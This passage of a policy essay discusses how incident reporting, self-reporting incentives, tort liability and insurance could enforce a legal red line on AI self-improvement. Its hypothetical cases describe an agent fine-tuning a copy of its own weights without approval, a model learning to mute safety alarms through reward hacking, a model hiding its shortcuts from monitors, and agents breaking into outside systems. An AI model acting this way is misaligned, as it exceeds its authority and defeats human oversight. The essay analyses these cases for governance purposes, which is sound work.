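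Lowering the threshold would bring the smaller Claude models back in, but it would also cover more companies that are far from the frontier, and efficiency gains would eventually make the new threshold obsolete too. An alternative is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. A better algorithm lowers the loss even when the amount of computation stays the same, so a limit based on loss would capture some of the gains that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One obvious difficulty is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns during reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at writing code.

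California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature then decides whether to act on them. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders can't currently tell with any reliability which of those models the law covers.

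## How would a duty to report self-improvement incidents work?

A duty aimed at the red line would require companies to report when an AI system improves itself or a successor without permission or past a set limit, even if nobody is harmed. No state law or EU rule clearly requires this today. Other industries have run incident reporting schemes for decades, and some of those schemes failed.

### Two channels

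*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and groups the design choices into seven dimensions. The first is the system's goal, which constrains most of the others. The goal can be to hold companies accountable or to help everyone learn from mistakes, but few systems manage both because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information.

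Enforcing a red line requires both accountability and early news of mistakes, so the simplest solution is probably two separate reporting channels. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a closed session with 36 experts in December 2025, similarly recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. The table applies the seven dimensions to self-improvement.

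| Dimension | Mandatory channel | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers, to a regulator | Staff, auditors, academics or companies, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, including cases that also breach security | The same |
| How far the risk has gone | A limit crossed, with or without harm | Near misses and weaknesses |
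| Enforcement | Fines for not reporting | No duty, and limited immunity for those who report |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows the company, the public does not | The receiving body removes names |
| What follows | A pause, an investigation and perhaps a penalty | Analysis, and a warning to other developers |

Who receives voluntary reports matters a lot. Pilots send theirs to NASA, which has no power over their licences. CAISI might have suited this role for AI, but the SAFE AI Act would turn it into a regulator.

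Collecting reports from several sources also helps. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and at least ten smaller reporting systems supplemented the main one. However, a bird strike is usually nobody's fault, so people have little reason to hide it.

A law that required reports only after harm would miss most of the evidence, because most safety incidents do no damage. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm, but even a duty that covered near misses may be too narrow, because a company could cross a red line on self-improvement without endangering anyone at the time. The mandatory duty would therefore have to depend on what the system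 did or which procedure the company broke, whatever the outcome.

### A specimen trigger

A legislature might write the trigger like this:

> This duty covers work in which an AI system changes one of a frontier developer's most capable models or an intended successor, or runs training or experiments for that purpose. The developer must stop the work, and report it within 72 hours, once it reasonably believes that such work has occurred and that:
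>
> (a) no authorised person approved the specific work beforehand; or
>
> (b) the work exceeded a limit on computing power, running time or number of rounds, set by law or by the developer's written plan.

The wording refers to the developer's most capable models because a compute threshold would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. It requires the company to stop before it reports because agents that finish a round of improvements every six hours could complete 12 more in the 72 hours before the report was due.

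An agent assigned to fix a fault in data-processing software might work out that a better version of itself would finish sooner, find idle chips and start fine-tuning a copy of its own weights. If nobody had approved this, clause (a) would apply once an engineer realised what the agent was doing.

But clause (a) is also too broad, because research agents may start training jobs all day. If a company's agents start 100,000 small jobs a year and 0.5% of them lack a clear approval, the company would have to send the regulator 500 reports, nearly all of them trivial. A minimum size of 10²¹ operations, roughly four days' work for eight H100 chips, would exempt most quick tests. It would probably also exempt some important ones, since many algorithmic innovations have apparently needed less hardware than that. Letting companies report the small cases in a monthly batch might be a better compromise.

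The same clause can be too narrow. The draft asks for approval of the specific work because a manager could otherwise give agents standing permission to run any training they find useful. But the engineer who approved 400 specific changes in twenty minutes would still meet that requirement.

Clause (b) works better when an approved process exceeds its limits. Suppose a company lets agents run a loop overnight in which they change the training recipe, train a small test model, keep the changes that help, and repeat. The written plan allows 20 rounds, but a counter fails and the loop runs for 31. The logs record the number of rounds, so nobody has to judge what an engineer understood.

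The weakness of clause (b) is that companies set their own limits. A rival that allowed itself 1,000 rounds would have nothing to report after 900, and neither would a company without a written limit. The clause would penalise the more cautious company unless a regulator set a maximum, or at least required every plan to include a numerical limit.

Neither clause covers gradual change, which may be the most likely route to RSI. The share of a company's research done by AI might climb from 40% to 90% over 18 months. If managers approved every step and no step broke a limit, the company would never have to report. A third clause could require a report when the share passed 80%, but the share would depend on how the company measured it. If agents write 95% of the code and people choose every experiment, AI's share is 95% when measured by code written and zero when measured by experiments chosen.

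Regular reports would suit this case better than incident reports. Every quarter, each company could send the regulator the same few figures, such as the percentage of training jobs that agents started and the median time a person spent on each approval. The engineer's three-second reviews would stand out. Staff could inflate the approval time by leaving the page open, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the records. But the regulator would see the trend even if nobody had agreed where the line was.

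### The proposals in California and Congress

California's November recommendations include elements of both approaches. The Governor called for wider reporting of safety incidents, transparency into automated AI research, and the power to cap RSI. A cap would give clause (b) a limit that companies had not written for themselves. The recommendations would also require independent verification throughout training, and a verifier who was there might notice an incident that the company had failed to report. The legislature would still have to define which incidents count.

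The original version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, is more detailed. It would create a confidential channel for reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Members of the public could also use the channel, but the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports.

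Three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. None mentions self-improvement, but the first might cover some of it by accident. It includes unauthorised "modification" of a frontier model's weights and doesn't require a human to be responsible. An incident in which an agent fine-tuned its own weights without permission could therefore qualify, though the company might argue that changing a copy is different. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office leaves out the word "modification", which suggests that the sponsors were mainly thinking about theft. The loop that ran for 31 rounds would count only if it amounted to loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

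Like SB 53, the July bill would also require large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The revised bill counts RSI as a catastrophic risk, so if it keeps this duty, the summaries would have to address automated research. That would help reveal gradual change, but the incident triggers would still miss an authorised self-improvement loop that stayed under control and deceived nobody.

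The reporting channel in the July bill is less confidential than it sounds, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the same section would let them sue for violations. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, since an employee could presumably use the public channel to report an incident. But the reporting section doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so, and it offers no channel for reporting other breaches, such as ignoring a safety framework.

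The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own incident reporting duties. The revised bill and its two main rivals would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues, so California could make self-improvement a trigger for reporting without waiting for Congress. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, as Newsroom America reported in *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

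### Why would a company report itself?

If self-improvement beyond a limit were illegal, a company that reported it would be admitting that it broke the law. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so the law can require them to report, but a company may still prefer to stay silent and risk being caught.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1994 article, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They showed that a government can offer a lower penalty to violators who report themselves without weakening deterrence, provided the lower penalty is about equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. If r is the penalty after a report, s the penalty for a violator who hides and p the chance of having to pay it, a risk-neutral violator reports when:

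r < p × s

Suppose the fine is $100 million and a company that hides a violation has a 20% chance of paying it, so the expected penalty is $20 million. The government then lowers the fine to $19 million for any company that reports itself. A company that would gain $10 million from crossing the line still obeys, because either penalty is larger than the gain. A company that would gain $50 million crosses the line under either rule, but it now prefers to report. Deterrence hardly changes, and the government learns of every such violation instead of one in five.

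Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits of self-reporting. The government saves money because it doesn't have to find the violators who report, and violators who dislike risk can pay a known fine instead of facing an uncertain one. For AI, earlier warning may be more valuable than either benefit.

Too large a discount for self-reporting would undermine the red line. If the government cut the fine for self-reporters to $5 million, a company with $10 million to gain would cross the line, report the violation and keep the remaining $5 million. Full immunity therefore makes more sense for accidents than for deliberate violations.

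The model also leaves out costs that could matter more to an AI company than the fine. A report can lead to lawsuits, delays and leaked secrets. OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face hack did not spare it a subpoena and a lawsuit. On the other hand, a company caught hiding a violation may lose customers and staff as well as paying the fine. If c is the additional cost of reporting and h the additional cost of being caught, the company reports when:

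r + c < p × (s + h)

Let c be $15 million and h be $50 million, and keep the $100 million fine and 20% chance of punishment. The right-hand side is $30 million, so the company reports if its reduced fine is below $15 million. If the chance of punishment is only 5%, the right-hand side falls to $7.5 million, and the company stays silent even if the government waives the fine for reporting. The fine for hiding would then have to exceed $250 million for the company to report in exchange for full immunity.

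SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough in this example, even with a 20% chance of punishment. The July FRONTIER Act might be, because it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Hiding an incident for a year could therefore cost $365 million. With a 5% chance of punishment, the expected cost of silence would be about $21 million, more than the $15 million cost of reporting. The reporting section does not reduce the fine for a company that comes forward late.

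Self-reporting therefore depends on the other ways a violation might be discovered. A company that expects an employee to disclose a violation has a reason to report it first, but that reason weakens as automation reduces the number of employees who know about it. Auditors could replace some of these employees as people who might reveal a violation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

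### Aviation

Many proposals for AI incident reporting cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their own mistakes and the hazards they notice. NASA removes their names, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

The immunity is limited in roughly the way Kaplow and Shavell's model implies it should be. Under FAA policy, a pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't involve a crime or an accident. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record that the pilot broke the rule. Pilots therefore gain little by breaking a rule on purpose and then reporting it.

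ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim conclude that it has revealed hazards that other sources missed. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient, but it doesn't show what fraction of their mistakes they report or how many accidents the system has prevented.

A trusted recipient was evidently not enough to make a copy of ASRS succeed on the railways. NASA runs the railway version too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

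### Data breaches

Data breach laws are a closer match for a mandatory duty, because they require companies to disclose something embarrassing. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have protected data better because they had to report breaches.

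The same study found that companies exploited a gap in some states' definitions. These states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Under the specimen trigger, a company could exploit the word "approved" in a similar way.

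Unreported incidents are hard to count, but the FBI had an unusually good view of them in one case because its agents spent seven months inside the network of Hive, a group that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. In January 2023 the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. This shows how rarely victims come forward by choice, even when somebody else committed the crime. It doesn't measure how many companies break reporting laws, because many of the victims probably had no legal duty to tell the police.

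Companies also seem to hide the worst cases. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and 3.6% after the withheld ones. Investors might have been partly punishing companies for hiding the attacks, but the authors concluded that managers withhold the more severe ones. They estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

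### A few rivals with secrets

Voluntary reporting is harder in AI than in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can offer to protect pilots' licences, but AI researchers are not licensed. They are more likely to fear retaliation from their employer, which a regulator's promise of immunity would not prevent.

Removing names from reports also protects companies less when there are so few of them. If five companies are at the frontier, each can rule itself out and has a one-in-four chance of guessing who filed an anonymous report. A detail about the hardware or the training method could identify the company.

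These reports would also be more sensitive than those in aviation. Airlines can usually warn each other about a confusing runway sign without helping a competitor, but rivals could use a full report on an agent that found a better training method to train a better model. The receiving body would have to keep the method secret and publish only the lesson, for example that agents had found a way around a particular kind of spending limit.

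Breach notification depends partly on victims, who may notice fraud on their accounts and complain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies disclosed more cases that month in which agents had broken into outside systems during testing, including government websites. Someone outside the company might have discovered those break-ins anyway. An unauthorised training run may leave evidence only on the company's own computers, so p is likely to be lower.

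Having only a few companies helps a mandatory system because a regulator can get to know each one and compare their reports. If similar companies average 12 incidents a year, and incidents occur independently, a company with the same underlying rate would have about a one in 160,000 chance of a year with none. A report of zero would therefore justify an inspection, although the company might simply have set itself looser limits or stopped looking for problems.

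A reporting duty would need a separate duty to keep logs, because companies may keep poorer records if they fear what a report will lead to. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately document less when they expect their records to appear in court. The regulator also needs the power to act on what it learns. The Future Society writes that without enforcement, reporting requirements "document incidents faster without preventing them".

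Companies could share some mistakes more easily. For example, a developer might discover that it accidentally penalized a model whenever its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. The model may then have learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

This is the kind of report a voluntary channel should attract, since other developers could easily make the same mistake. It would not meet the specimen trigger, because the error would be in how the developer trained the model, not in anything an AI system did without permission. Disclosure would probably do the developer little harm, since it would only warn rivals about a method that doesn't work. A company would give away an advantage, however, if it reported that its agents had secretly found a successful method.

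An error like this would also show a limit of any reporting duty. A company can report only what it notices, and it will notice less if the model has learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

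## Could liability for harm restrain developers?

Tort law makes people compensate those they wrongfully injure. A company may therefore have to pay for a mistake it couldn't report because it hadn't noticed it. The prospect of compensation gives victims and their lawyers a reason to find out what the company missed. Tort law also applies to universities and hobbyists, and most of it already exists. Its weakness as a way to enforce a red line is that it requires someone to have been hurt already.

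### One accident and three kinds of claim

Suppose one of the 400 changes the engineer approved in twenty minutes altered how the next model earned points in training. On simulated industrial tasks, the agent rewarded the model for setting off fewer alarms. The model learned to prevent faults, but also to silence alarms. The company sold the model to a city water utility, where it muted a warning while a pump was adding too much of a chemical. Sixty people fell ill, and their losses came to $50 million.

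Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents in the United States. The victims would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. Courts often judge reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a proper review of the 400 changes would have cost $200,000 and cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point, it would have prevented $500,000 of expected harm, so skipping it was negligent.

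Causation is harder to prove. The victims have to show that a careful reviewer would probably have rejected the change, but rewarding fewer alarms can look sensible. They also have to show that the model would not have muted the alarm if the change had not been made. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the change, which could cost more than the victims are claiming. Even then, the company could argue that the model would have done something equally harmful.

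A defendant is also generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Developers have known for years that models exploit faulty scoring, so the victims in this case have a good answer if the company argues that nobody could have predicted that an AI system's scoring rule would poison a utility's customers. Their answer would be weaker if nobody had seen that kind of flaw before, which becomes more likely as AI systems do more of the design. A company could then weaken the case against it by supervising less, unless the court treated the lack of supervision itself as careless.

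Under product liability, the victims would have to prove that the model was defective when it left the company and that the defect injured them. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a person claiming a design defect would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Here the alternative is the same model without one scoring rule. The victims would no longer need to know how long the engineer spent on the review, but they would still have to show that the rule caused the model's behaviour.

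Victims have to prove the least under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. But this rule covers only harm that results from whatever makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so the company could still argue that a chemical overdose is an ordinary industrial accident.

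| Type of claim | What the sixty victims must prove | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation, damage | That a careful review would have prevented the accident |
| Product liability | A defect, causation, damage | That the scoring rule made the model mute the alarm |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Causation, damage, harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | That training frontier AI belongs in this category |

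### When liability works better than regulation

Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know the risks better than the government does. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably not be sued for it.

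Frontier AI has all four features. Developers know more than officials, and inspecting automated research is expensive. But the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns, and victims might never trace their injuries to a particular model. Shavell thought society should often use liability and regulation together.

Writers on AI law disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on everyone else. According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Weil, *Liability for AI Harms*, the amount a company can expect to pay also rises with the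 risks it takes. Under liability, nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. That helps when a red line is as hard to define as the one on self-improvement, but only if the company is able to pay for the harm it causes.

Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But under strict liability, a company with $2 billion in assets can lose at most $2 billion. The precaution cuts its expected loss by only 0.5% of that, or $10 million, so the company won't take it.

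A negligence rule gives such companies a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The precaution then removes the whole 1% chance of having to pay.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | When it takes the $30 million precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Never |
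| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million | Under negligence only |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under both rules |

Strict liability could therefore make a start-up less careful than a negligence rule would. This assumes a court can tell whether the company took care, and the case of the 400 approvals suggests courts often can't. Neither rule does much to restrain a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars.

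### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophes in advance

Even the richest developer could not pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this size, and proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases where compensation is still possible.

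Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts usually award them to punish malice or recklessness, but the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that they should make up for the harm an injurer never pays for. Under this rule, if a company escapes three lawsuits in four, the fourth plaintiff would receive four times the loss. Weil applies similar reasoning to catastrophes that nobody could sue over.

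Let q be the chance that a project causes a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and p the chance that the same project causes a smaller accident for which a court can make the company pay. The additional damages after the smaller accident are:

D = (q × H) ÷ p

Suppose a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the smaller accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the company has to pay $10 billion when that accident happens for its expected payment to equal the expected harm.

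The poisoning at the water utility could be such an accident. With ordinary damages of $50 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay them, the company expects to lose $50,000. A $2 million precaution that halved both risks would save only $25,000, so the company would have no financial reason to take it. With the additional $10 billion, the expected loss rises to $10.05 million and the precaution would save about $5 million, so the company would take it, even though the catastrophe itself could never lead to a lawsuit.

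The example works partly because it values the catastrophe at only $10 trillion. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million or more, so the deaths of all eight billion people would be valued at at least $80 quadrillion. At the same probabilities, the additional damages would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil's method therefore works best for disasters well short of extinction, or when the additional damages can be spread across many smaller accidents. If the chance of an accident that could lead to a lawsuit were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the additional damages for the $10 trillion catastrophe would be only $100 million.

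### Objections to Weil's proposal

The proposal could encourage companies to prevent small accidents rather than catastrophes. For example, a developer might add a rule that stops its model from touching alarms at water utilities. This would halve the chance of a lawsuit and save the company about $5 million, but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The rule could even make matters worse, because small accidents warn people about larger ones. Weil accepts this objection in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He says the additional damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

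Economists measure that kind of link as an elasticity. If reducing the chance of smaller accidents by 10% typically reduced the chance of a catastrophe by 2%, the elasticity would be 0.2. A simple version of Weil's condition would multiply the $10 billion by 0.2, leaving $2 billion. A careful review of everything an agent changes in a training recipe might have a high elasticity, since it could catch many kinds of flaw. The special rule about alarms would have an elasticity close to zero. Adjusting for elasticity answers the objection in principle, but the court would also have to estimate the elasticity.

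The largest practical problem is probably proving the size of the risk. Nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. In the example, the additional damages would be $100 billion at the higher probability and $1 billion at the lower. One reply is that leaving the risk out of damages treats it as zero, which is also a guess. Courts could start from the risk assessments that developers already have to prepare under California's SB 53. But if those assessments could determine damages, companies would have a strong reason to estimate the risk as low.

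The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's $10 billion would be 200 times the victims' $50 million loss. A ratio of nine would cap the award at $450 million, which would add only $450,000 to the expected loss, less than 5% of what the formula requires.

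The proposal has some support in precedent, because the Supreme Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant might have done. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its target much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a global catastrophe would be outside the case. Courts have given legislatures more freedom when a statute sets the amount of damages, so a state could try writing Weil's formula into law. Even so, it would be risky to count on an award of 200 times the loss surviving an appeal.

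In the same article, Weil says that most of the criticism comes from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposal could become law, not from people who object to it on its merits. But the constitutional objection, at least, depends on neither doubt.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem. If the law required every frontier developer to carry $10 billion of cover, a company with $4 billion in assets could no longer ignore the other $6 billion of damage from a $10 billion accident, because it would pay for that risk through its annual premium. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, the premium would have to be at least $100 million. A precaution that cost $30 million and halved the risk would reduce the premium by $50 million, so the company would save money by taking it.

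Insurance premiums also give developers a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. An insurer could charge more to cover AI systems that improve themselves without human supervision, or refuse to cover them. That would come close to a privately enforced red line, and the insurer would have reason to check developers carefully because it would lose money if it didn't.

But the premium falls only if the insurer can see that the developer is being careful. If it can't, careful and careless companies pay the same, and insurance protects the careless company from the cost of its own accidents. An insurer reading the log of 400 approvals would have as much trouble as a government inspector judging whether the engineer understood what they were approving.

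Weil's current framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a February 2026 talk. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likewise argued that clear liability rules, combined with incentives to insure, could lead the market to give public safety a higher priority. It added that many of the report's transparency measures would also make liability work better. Transparency helps because insurers and plaintiffs both need to know what happened. However, California and New York do not generally allow companies to insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, because this would defeat the purpose of the punishment. Weil's punitive damages serve a different purpose,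 but a legislature would probably still have to make an exception for them.

Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS points out that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Supporters of a red line might welcome that result for self-improving AI, but a legislature that wanted to allow some frontier development would have to find someone willing to insure it.

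The US government created such a market for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at about that level, which helped persuade insurers to take part. A similar scheme for AI could pay Weil's $10 billion award. But a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost more than 600 times the nuclear pool, so a cap would bring back the judgment-proof problem for the worst cases.

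### European law

The European Union has gone further than the United States in adapting liability to AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so victims don't have to argue in court that it is one. They have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the company was careless.

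The directive also makes the causal link easier to prove. Once the victims have a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victims show that they are likely. If the poisoning had happened in Europe, the sixty victims would probably not need to retrain the model. The company could still try to rebut the presumption, but that may be difficult if an AI agent designed the scoring and nobody at the company can explain the result.

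However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, so the utility could not use it to recover its own costs. A company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer might try this defence when an AI system has produced an entirely new kind of flaw. A model that a company uses only to train other models is not on the market, so it could lead to liability only through the products it helped to make.

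A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who have to prove fault. If a developer had breached a duty of care, such as certain duties in the AI Act, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, courts would have presumed that it caused the output. This would have helped enforce a red line, because a company that broke a rule on human oversight would have had to explain why the breach didn't matter. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and others not covered by the Product Liability Directive therefore have to rely mainly on each country's fault rules.

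### American proposals for and against liability

The United States has no comparable federal law. The strongest proposal for strict liability is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill that any state legislature could adopt. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The bill would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The sixty illnesses would not meet this threshold, but the victims might have a claim if the accident had shut down the city's water supply.

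Several provisions suit cases where one model trains another. A company could not defend itself by claiming that its AI acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Liability would extend to every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including those whose work on a predecessor model contributed to the capabilities that caused the harm. If the agent that wrote the scoring rule had come from a second frontier developer, the victims could recover full damages from either company, and the two companies would then divide the cost. The engineer's review would not affect whether the companies had to pay.

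The bill would also avoid one of the gaps in the reporting laws. It uses a threshold of more than 10²⁶ training operations to determine which developers it covers, but defines a frontier model by its capabilities. A company that had once trained a model above the threshold would therefore be liable for its smaller models too. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

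According to the summary, victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence, though victims would still have to trace the catastrophe to a particular model. But the bill doesn't require insurance, and the institute says that no insurer could absorb some of these harms, so even a victim who proves their case could be left with a claim against a bankrupt company. The bill also exempts universities, so it wouldn't deter academic researchers.

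The institute has also published a less radical model bill on product liability. One of its findings is that existing frameworks have given "inconsistent results" for software and AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Courts would consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before deployment when deciding whether a model was defective, according to the bill's one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The twenty-minute review would therefore be relevant again, as evidence of weak human control. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

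In Congress, liability has received less attention than regulation. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced that the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers, but did not mention a new right for victims to sue. The act would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could probably still adopt the ARCH Act. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

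Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks among senators about a statutory duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would let the government apply the negligence standard before an accident. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

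Other bills would protect developers from lawsuits. In April 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill separate from the reporting law that the state later enacted. The bill would shield a developer from liability for critical harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, the developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

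SB 3444 would do almost the opposite of the ARCH Act. A hurried review is probably careless but might not be reckless, so the families of 100 people killed in a similar accident might have no claim, even though the sixty people who fell ill could still sue for negligence. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks without giving them immunity, which weakens the argument that such a shield is useful because it rewards companies for publishing safety reports.

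Federal law could also block state liability rules. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A new state strict liability law could well have counted as such an obligation. The revised bill would probably allow such a law.

### Crossing the line without hurting anyone

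Negligence, product liability and the ARCH Act all require an injury. A company that let its agents design a much more capable model without supervision would have crossed a red line, but nobody would have grounds to sue unless the model hurt someone. Courts do not usually treat a slightly higher chance of a future catastrophe as an injury. They can sometimes order a defendant to stop before harm occurs, but the person asking would have to know about the training run and would normally have to show that serious harm is likely and imminent.

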